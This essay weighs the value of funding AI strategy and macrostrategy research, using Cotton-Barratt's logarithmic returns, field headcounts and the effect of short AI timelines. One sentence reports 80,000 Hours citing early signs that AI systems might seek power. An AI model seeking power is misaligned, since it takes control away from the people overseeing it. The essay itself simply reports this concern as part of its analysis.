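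This is more direct evidence that decision-makers use the research than anything in the 80,000 Hours profile, because it comes from someone whose job was to help allocate the money. But Cotra didn't name a grant that would have been different without the research, and "useful" could mean anything from changing a budget to making her more confident in an existing plan. Some of the analysis also came from within Open Philanthropy or from people close to it. Cotra thought the world should ideally invest much more in this type of work, but researchers hadn't yet divided it into well-defined problems that many newcomers could take on.

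A detailed account of one decision shows that many things can influence a funder at once. Daniel led Open Philanthropy's evaluation of Wytham Abbey, a house near Oxford that hosted events for the effective altruism movement. He recommended that Open Philanthropy stop funding the project and that the owner sell the house, mainly because a cost-effectiveness analysis found that the running costs of past events clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for their benefits.

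In November 2022, Open Philanthropy had raised its standard for grants. Daniel wrote that the project would have comfortably met the old standard. He also considered the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the likely return on property compared with shares, and background assumptions about the strategic value of different kinds of events. Earlier strategy research could have influenced those assumptions, and perhaps the new standard too. But even Daniel, who did the evaluation, would struggle to say how much any particular paper contributed to the decision. He thought it was hard to say confidently what he would have recommended if the project had looked more promising.

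Daniel now works on the Short Timelines Special Projects team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which 80,000 Hours lists among the places to do macrostrategy research. Researchers there, like those at GiveWell, don't have to search for a funder, so a good answer from them should be much more likely to affect a grant than one from an outsider. The reader of *A case for strategy research* made a similar exception for work tied to a funder's decisions. If in-house teams take over the questions that funders most want answered, outside groups will have to rely more on new ideas or other audiences to make a difference.

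Some outside groups have other audiences. Forethought advises AI companies, so it can reach decision-makers directly, and the AI Futures Project writes its scenarios for a wide readership. In both cases, the useful evidence would be a company or government saying what it changed as a result. Rethink Priorities claims that its research led a foundation to move $8 million. The claim includes a specific sum and decision, as useful evidence should, but it concerns lead exposure, not AI.

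### Why the two Oxford institutes closed

The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute have both closed. At least for the Future of Humanity Institute, the available explanations don't suggest that the closure reflected the value of its research. The institute blames "administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Its final report, by the former senior research fellow Anders Sandberg, describes "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", according to the Oxford Times.

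Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* quotes the institute's complaint about the effort it took to get one small grant into its account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The faculty's freeze on hiring and fundraising then drove away lead researchers and most of a promising group of junior ones. The faculty has not made its reasons public. In a statement, the university called the closure a difficult decision and thanked the institute for an important contribution to its field.

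Most of this account comes from the institute's side. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024) reproduces the abstract of the final report, in which Sandberg warns that the report is neither unbiased nor complete. In a passage on why the institute failed, the report says that misunderstandings multiply when organisations think and communicate very differently, but also that the institute itself made serious missteps.

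An institute that isn't allowed to raise money can close even if donors would have supported it, so the closure is weak evidence of how much they valued its work. It better illustrates the drawbacks of basing such research at a university. Oxford gave the institute standing that a small nonprofit would have lacked, but also let a faculty with other priorities stop its work. Some of that work continued elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at the institute, had already become independent, and former staff moved to other organisations.

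The reasons for the Global Priorities Institute's closure are less clear. Open Philanthropy made its last grant to the institute in October 2023, but that alone doesn't show whether the funder lost interest or the institute stopped asking. The institute said in its closing statement that a community of interested researchers would continue many of its lines of research. Someone who helped write one of its research agendas argued on the EA Forum that a successful field eventually has most of its impact through people at other institutions, and saw the fact that most global priorities research now happens outside the institute as a sign of maturity.

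The institute did achieve measurable results through its second route to impact. It held 20 academic workshops, and its pre-doctoral programme for economists led to 14 placements at universities including Stanford, Chicago and MIT. If some of these economists later study how to set global priorities or advise governments, the institute's largest effects may come decades after it closed. By then it will be even harder to tell what these economists would have worked on without it.

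## How returns fall as the field grows and as AI timelines shorten

Few people still do strategy research full time now that the two Oxford institutes have closed. The next researcher could be unusually valuable, because new entrants to a small field can still work on its best questions. Their value depends on how fast those questions run out and how many years remain to use the answers.

### The logarithmic rule

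If returns to a field are logarithmic, x units of resources produce value k × ln(x) plus a constant, where k describes how much the field has to offer. The next unit adds about k/x. Each doubling adds k × ln(2), or about 0.69k, so growing from 10 researchers to 20 does as much good as growing from 1,000 to 2,000.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed this rule for fields made up of many separate problems, such as a science or a campaign for several related policies. He developed it at the Global Priorities Project to predict what extra research funding would achieve. He considers it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation.

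Cotton-Barratt's support for logarithmic returns is partly empirical. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should rise in a straight line. Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that science follows this pattern, with first-rate discoveries arriving at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of newly approved drugs in the US has also risen in a roughly straight line despite exponential growth in resources, though he says it is unclear whether this is entirely because companies found the easiest drugs first. People's quality of life also seems to rise with roughly the logarithm of what they consume. These examples come from areas much larger and older than AI strategy.

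The theoretical argument assumes that problems vary enormously in difficulty and that their difficulty has little to do with their benefit. Suppose ten problems take about one year of work each, ten take 10 years each and ten take 100 years each. Researchers who start with the easiest will finish the first ten in 10 years of work, the next ten in 100 and the last ten in 1,000. Solving each group of ten does about as much good as solving the one before, but takes ten times as much work.

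The logarithmic rule can hold approximately even if researchers don't pick the easiest problems first. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar curve if they know everything and always choose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost. If they know nothing and work on all the problems at once, returns fall a little more slowly. He tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Raising resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal value by a factor of about 1.4, whereas the logarithmic rule predicts 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. The gap arises because, as problems run out, researchers crowd onto the few that remain. He doubts that this happens much in practice, since work in a field usually opens up new questions.

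The rule works less well at the start of a field, when returns may be higher than it predicts, and at the end, when they may be lower. Cotton-Barratt cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Under the square root, quadrupling the size of a field halves the value of the next person, whereas under the logarithm it cuts that value to a quarter.

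Cotton-Barratt also excludes fields where one discovery is far more important than the next. Strategy research may well be such a field, because the realisation that AI could be an existential risk probably mattered more than dozens of later refinements. He suggests treating such a field as a single problem of unknown difficulty. Expected returns are still roughly logarithmic, because nobody knows when the big discovery will come, but actual returns will arrive in jumps.

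### What the headcounts imply

Suppose 50 people work on strategy and 1,000 on direct safety. The next strategy researcher adds 1/50 of the k for strategy, and the next safety researcher adds 1/1,000 of the k for safety. The two are worth the same if the k for strategy is one twentieth of the k for safety, which means that doubling the number of strategy researchers is worth a twentieth as much as doubling the number of safety researchers.

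More recent counts give a similar answer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The LessWrong estimate from April 2026 is roughly 2,000 for the whole field. 80,000 Hours estimates that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated AI macrostrategy work. The table gives the k that strategy needs, as a fraction of the k for safety, for one more person to be worth the same in both.

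| People in direct safety work | 25 in strategy | 40 in strategy | 60 in strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (technical only) | 1/24 | 1/15 | 1/10 |
| 1,100 (with non-technical work) | 1/44 | 1/28 | 1/18 |
| 2,000 | 1/80 | 1/50 | 1/33 |

The counts are rough. A technical researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought that the 2025 analysis missed many people whose employers don't call themselves safety organisations. He estimated that his own centre had about 18 people, while the analysis counted 10. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought the analysis counted too many people there, since perhaps a quarter of the 25 included did relevant work. Errors like these could change the required fraction by a factor of about two.

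k is much less well known for strategy research than for medical research. Cotton-Barratt estimates k for medical research from its results. If spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months, and a doubling adds about 14 months. Strategy research has no agreed measure of output comparable to life expectancy. A donor can calculate that strategy research needs a k of at least one fifteenth, but must then judge whether k is that high.

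Headcounts also make strategy look more neglected than it is. In Cotton-Barratt's rule, x is everything that people have invested in a field, including the work of those who have left. The Future of Humanity Institute's work still counts, for example, because the easy discoveries it made before it closed can't be made again. If strategy has averaged 30 people over 20 years, which is a guess, it has received 600 person-years of work. Technical safety has grown by about 21% a year, according to the 2025 analysis, and a field that grew to 600 people at that rate has received about 3,500 person-years. On these figures, strategy needs a k about one sixth as large as safety's, instead of one fifteenth.

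### If returns fall more slowly

The advantage of a small field also shrinks if returns fall more slowly than the logarithmic rule implies. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an EA Forum post, considers how much money a funder could spend at each level of cost-effectiveness. If that amount follows a power law, with a huge number of poor options and very few excellent ones, and the funder takes the best first, then marginal value is proportional to x^−η, where x is the total spent and η depends on the power law. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1 and fall more slowly when η is below 1.

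Open Philanthropy has said that it thinks of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default (η = 1), but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns with an η of 0.375. The choice of η matters a lot when comparing 40 strategy researchers with 600 technical safety researchers. If k is the value of the first unit of work in each field, work at the margin is equally valuable in both fields when strategy's k is one fifteenth of technical safety's for an η of 1, about a quarter for 0.5, and more than a third for 0.375.

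In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt said he was still drawn to his own assumptions for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs, but thought something like the power law might be right for a funder's opportunities, because there could be lots of mediocre research to pay for, especially once the funder advertises. The post's author replied that Cotton-Barratt's own example of 100 problems fits a power law with η equal to 1, so the two models differ less than they seem. The author left the empirical question of η's value to people who work in each field.

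### If the first researchers achieve little

In *A case for strategy research*, Rozendal and colleagues describe three levels of research. Values research is about what to aim for, strategy research is about how best to achieve it, and tactics research is about how to carry out the plan, for instance how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI. They expect the total value of each level to follow an S-curve, so that marginal value first rises and then falls, whereas under the logarithmic rule the first people in a field are always the most valuable.

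In their account, early work at any level is slow for two reasons. Researchers may not have settled the level above, and people who are unsure of their values, for example, will often plan for the wrong thing. The problems are also tangled and vague, so somebody has to identify the main questions first. After that, more projects succeed, and each success suggests several new questions. Later, once researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable, the next person does more good at the level below.

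Rozendal and colleagues recommend doing research at the highest level that new information could still change substantially. For existential risk, they think that level is strategy, because the goal is reasonably settled but the plan isn't. With strategic clarity, they write, people would know who the relevant actors are, what actions are available and what those might lead to, which sequences of actions are good, how to rank the resulting plans, and that they had missed nothing important. Rozendal and colleagues think the field has only a basic understanding of each of these.

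That list is so long and demanding that a field could always fall short of it. It is evidence that a lot remains unknown, but not that another researcher could find it out. The sceptical reader of the post put strategy research near the top of the S-curve, while the post itself places it much lower.

The value of adding one more person doesn't show whether a field's returns are rising or falling. On an S-shaped (logistic) curve, marginal value is about 19% of its maximum both when a field has produced 5% of its eventual value and when it has produced 95%. The two cases call for opposite funding decisions, because expanding the field brings it closer to its most productive period in the first case and yields less and less in the second.

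Watching how the field changes would test the disagreement more easily than the sceptic's challenge to produce valuable research within a few years, because the authors' model makes a more specific prediction. If strategy is approaching its productive period, a growing share of projects should produce something that funders or AI companies use, and each success should raise new questions that other researchers take up. If strategy is past that period, the share should fall and people should move into tactics. Someone could check this by following every project that a few groups start each year. New technology could also restart the process, and the authors accept that later discoveries may raise new questions at a higher level.

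### Why the field is small

Prioritisation research was tiny in 2014 as well. In *Cause prioritization research*, Grace found three nonprofits devoted to searching for the best causes, with about $3 million a year between them. One of them, the Global Priorities Project, had a single researcher. Grace illustrated the potential of such research with a hypothetical example. If $5 million of research made 0.1% of American philanthropy 5% better for ten years, it would be worth $150 million of extra giving, or 30 times its cost.

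But Grace also regarded the field's small size as some evidence against it, since many people might have wanted to fund it and apparently hadn't. Under the logarithmic rule, if everyone had divided money and people perfectly among fields, the next person would be worth the same in every field, and a field with a fifteenth of the people would have a fifteenth of the k. Anyone who argues for a field because it is neglected therefore has to explain why other people have passed up good opportunities. Grace's explanation is that the benefits of this research are spread thinly over many people, most of them in the future.

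*The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, a 2020 post by a former organiser of London's effective altruism community, gives more practical reasons. The author scored the movement's progress on five kinds of research:

| Research | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Shallow comparisons of many possible causes | 5 |
| How priorities change under different ethical views | 0 |
| How to do good with political power or influence instead of money | 2 |
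| Causes with good evidence other than randomised trials | 1 |
| Practical work on the long-term future | 6 |

The total is 14 out of 50, or 28%. The scores are the author's impressions, based on published plans rather than conversations with the organisations. Research closest to AI strategy scored highest, so the post makes a better case for more work on policy and ethics than for more AI macrostrategy.

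The author's main explanation is that an independent group has no obvious way to get its results used. A large funder can act on its own research, and a group like 80,000 Hours already has an audience, but a new organisation has to persuade somebody else to use its work. Existing groups also discourage new ones, since several of them used to do this work or something similar. Finally, the work needs people who can combine ethics, economics, history and international relations, and they are hard to find. GiveWell planned to expand its research in 2018 and 2019 but failed both times, mostly for lack of suitable staff.

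Some of these obstacles would make the next researcher less valuable too. If the field is small because funders ignore outside advice, they will probably ignore the next report. But if it is small because new groups wrongly believe that somebody else is doing the work, the next researcher could be very valuable. The author proposed getting a large funder to commit in advance to using the research, which would address the first obstacle. The author was also encouraged that much of the best recent work had come from individuals posting on the EA Forum, because it suggested that the questions weren't intractable.

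### Todd's case in 2020

Benjamin Todd made a more optimistic case that same week in 80,000 Hours' *Why I’ve come to think global priorities research is more important than I thought*. He thought each of his reasons weak by itself, but together they had changed his mind:

- The Global Priorities Institute had made good progress, for example on when donors should give and on whether the present is an unusually influential time.
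- He had come to appreciate how little anyone knew about what concern for the long-term future implies in practice.
- He had become more sympathetic to patient longtermism, the view that people who care about the long-term future should often save their resources for later. One reason was that he put less credence in very short AI timelines.
- AI safety had attracted much more money and many more people, and global priorities research seemed to have grown less.
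- The effective altruism movement had grown, so there was more for the research to improve.
- He believed that ideas were what mattered most about the movement, and that this field was perhaps its best chance of remaining an intellectual project.

He also gave some reasons for doubt. Economists were still hard to attract, some people had noticed a lack of major new arguments, and few people were able to contribute. He disclosed that two trustees of 80,000 Hours worked at the Global Priorities Institute.

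The growth of the movement is the reason that has held up best. Todd described the research as a multiplier on everyone else's work, so k for strategy should rise with the amount of direct work. Suppose each doubling of the number of strategy researchers makes a year's AI safety spending 1% more effective (a made-up figure). Manifund's figures for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, so a doubling is worth $18.5 million. Adding one researcher to a field of 40 is about 3.6% of a doubling, worth $660,000, or roughly twice the cost of a post at Forethought. With the 2025 total of $566 million, the same researcher would have been worth $200,000, less than the cost of the post. If the field grew to 80 people and spending stayed at its 2026 level, the next researcher's value would roughly equal the cost of the post.

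Todd qualified this in a footnote. Strictly speaking, he wrote, the value of research depends on something like the movement's size added up over its whole future, because discoveries made today only speed up later ones. Suppose today's research makes a useful discovery arrive in 2029 instead of 2030. The benefit is one year of better decisions, and its size depends on how much the movement spends in 2029. The movement's size in 2026 matters only as evidence of that spending. If the research also brings every later discovery forward by a year, the benefit continues for as long as the movement does. Todd found it less obvious on this analysis that the research had become more valuable, though the movement's current size is easier to measure than its future size.

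His footnote matters even more for people who expect advanced AI soon. If the movement's spending can make a difference for only a few more years, the sum over its future is mostly the spending in those years, and discoveries that would speed up research in the 2040s add very little.

### Few posts and few people to fill them

80,000 Hours argues that additional effort in macrostrategy could achieve a lot because the field is so neglected, but warns that jobs are few and employers are very selective. People can work independently or at a university instead, but 80,000 Hours guesses that this is usually less effective because they get less feedback and have fewer ways to reach decision-makers.

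The k/x rule applies to a researcher who adds to the total number of researchers, not to one who takes a post that a close runner-up would have filled. A donor who pays for an extra post adds a researcher, as long as the organisation can find and supervise one. If it can't, the extra money will do little good, even though the field has few people.

The shortage is partly due to the skills that 80,000 Hours looks for, which few applicants can demonstrate in advance. Researchers need to notice which questions matter, make progress on problems that nobody has defined, and keep going largely on their own without being able to check their conclusions against reality. Funding more research fellowships would probably add more researchers in the long run than advertising more senior posts, but the fellows might need several years to become productive.

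The size of the field also depends on who is counted. *Doing Prioritization Better* lists about 39 full-time researchers at GiveWell and 12 at Animal Charity Evaluators, and classes them all as setting priorities within one cause. Adding them to 40 AI macrostrategists would more than double the total without changing how many AI questions remain open. But a count of dedicated researchers leaves out grantmakers and staff at AI companies who answer strategy questions as part of another job, and their work does reduce the number of open questions. Neglect is best judged separately for each question, by asking who else would answer it and when.

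### What short timelines do to each input

AI timelines are estimates of the time until AI transforms the world. Shorter timelines affect every part of the break-even rule, in which the return on a research dollar is M × u × t × (r − 1) ÷ C.

Shorter AI timelines most clearly reduce counterfactual years, t. Suppose a project starts to redirect a funder's grants after two years, and the funder would otherwise have made the same change after five. The project produces three years of better grants if grants can still make a difference for ten years from now, two years if they can do so for only four, and none if they can do so for only two. In the two-year case, the same money spent on direct work would have started to help at once. A donor who thinks the two-year and ten-year cases equally likely should count 1.5 years.

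Short timelines may increase influenceable money, M. A funder who spends $3 billion evenly over 30 years gives away $100 million a year, but one who expects to need it all within three years gives away $1 billion a year. Speeding up a good decision by one year then affects ten times as much money. Strategy research therefore still has value under short timelines, but advice that arrives this year is far more valuable than advice that arrives in three years.

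The effect of shorter timelines on uptake, u, is less clear. Many ideas in this field have taken years to win acceptance, and there may not be that much time left. But a funder who has to place a lot of money quickly may be more open to advice and less likely to ask for more evidence. A grantmaker's own staff can probably take advantage of this better than an academic who publishes a paper.

The effectiveness ratio, r, could rise because urgent questions, such as which safety measures to fund before a particular generation of AI systems arrives, have large consequences. Rozendal and colleagues argue that strategy research is less likely to cause harm than action, partly because its advice is general and there is time to notice mistakes before anyone acts on it. But as the time between advice and action shrinks, people have less chance to correct bad advice.

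Short timelines also make early direct work more valuable. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the 1/x rule, where x is all the work people will do on a problem before they need the solution. If AI arrives soon, people will have done less work, so each piece of it matters more. He compared safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in the 50 years after that, using estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that work on it was 1.5 times as relevant because people could see more clearly what would help, and that the later problem would receive ten times as many resources. Multiplying these three factors makes work on early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable.

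In his second model, today's work also attracts people who do more work later. The answer then depends on the likelihoods of early and later arrival and on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work, so work on early arrival was worth about 0.66 times as much as work on later arrival (0.22 × 3). Individual estimates varied enough to reverse either model's result. Someone who now thinks that AI is as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following 50 years would replace the likelihood ratio of 0.22 with 1. If nothing else had changed, the first model would then give 15 and the second 3.

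Both models compare two kinds of safety work. They are relevant to strategy research because Cotton-Barratt thinks early arrival of AI favours work on the problem itself, while late arrival favours work that takes decades to produce results, such as encouraging careers in the field. Toby Ord had made a related argument in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, where he recommended putting more effort over the next decade into setting a course, improving skills and growing the field. That decade has passed. Anyone who still expects transformative AI to be many decades away could make the same recommendation today, but the article itself is no longer a reason to put strategy first.

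Strategy's neglect also matters less if the deadline is near. Suppose technical safety keeps growing by 21% a year from 2025 while strategy stays at 40 people. By 2035, technical safety will have received about 23,000 person-years of work and strategy about 1,000, so strategy needs a k about 1/23 as large to match technical safety's marginal value. If the deadline is 2028, the totals are about 6,100 and 720, and strategy needs a k about 1/9 as large.

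Rozendal and colleagues accepted most of this reasoning. They wrote that strategy research takes time to produce useful results, and that the more likely a dangerous event is to come soon, the more likely it is that people should act on their best guess. But they were very unsure about timelines, and thought that many steps people would take in a hurry, such as raising the alarm without nuance, would do damage if AI came later. Todd thought global priorities research looked good under most versions of longtermism except the most urgent ones, so people who have since moved to short timelines have to give up part of his case. In the February 2026 survey of leaders, those who expected AI soonest were keener than the rest on addressing misaligned AI.

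In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence doesn't allow anyone to be sure how soon AI will arrive, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how the community divides its efforts than for what each person does. He told Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. If he is right, some strategy researchers should assume there will be time to use their work, even if most people doing direct work assume there won't.

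### Strategy research now or later

80,000 Hours gives several reasons for postponing macrostrategy. Some already identified risks seem to be emerging, including early signs that AI systems might seek power and disputes between companies and governments over who controls AI. It may make sense to get through these dangers before asking what a flourishing society would look like. Later researchers will also know more about how AI is developing, and may have sophisticated AI tools to help with the hardest reasoning.

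However, 80,000 Hours argues that nobody knows which risks will be most urgent, because today's main concerns may prove unfounded and risks that sound speculative now may arrive suddenly. It also thinks it unwise to count on automating macrostrategy soon, because AI is much better at some tasks than at others. It concludes that some people should be looking ahead, but concedes that many macrostrategy questions probably aren't the most urgent.

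This is a good argument for having some macrostrategy researchers, but there are already dozens. The case for adding another depends on what they would study. Research on how to govern space might lose little by waiting ten years, if nobody is going to settle space before then. Research on whether to fund technical work or advocacy this year is useless once the money has been spent. Rozendal and colleagues mention that research also can't wait when a government is about to adopt a policy that would be hard to reverse.

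Waiting for research to become cheaper can lose more than it saves. In the break-even example, each year of delay to the $250,000 project forgoes improved grants with an expected value equal to $500,000 of present direct work. If AI tools made the research free in two years, waiting would save $250,000 but lose $1 million in expected value. Waiting would be better only if the expected loss were less than $125,000 a year, for example if the chance of persuading the funder were 1% instead of 5%.

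Automated research would also reduce the value of today's work by shortening the time the world would have gone without it. In the example of the paper that leads to a long-term fund, the paper's expected value was $19 million, of which $10 million came from a 10% chance that nobody else would ever have written it. If an AI system would have produced the same idea within five years, that case is worth $25 million instead of $100 million, and the paper's expected value falls to $11.5 million. Early work on ideas that might otherwise have stayed undiscovered for decades loses the most value.

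AI tools already do part of the work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* used Google's Gemini Deep Research to find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers by visiting their websites. The tool probably saved a lot of time, although a reader pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. Hazem used Claude to search for sources and ended up citing a forecast that didn't exist. Both tasks were searches for facts that other people could check.

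An AI system that could take over macrostrategy would also have to choose questions worth asking and judge answers that no experiment can test. AI progress in fields where a proof or an experiment can settle a question is therefore only limited evidence about how soon this will happen. If people struggle to tell good strategy research from bad, making it easier to produce could leave funders with many more reports and no better idea of which to follow. The main shortage would then be of people with the judgement to evaluate the reports, who are much the same people that strategy groups are now trying to hire.
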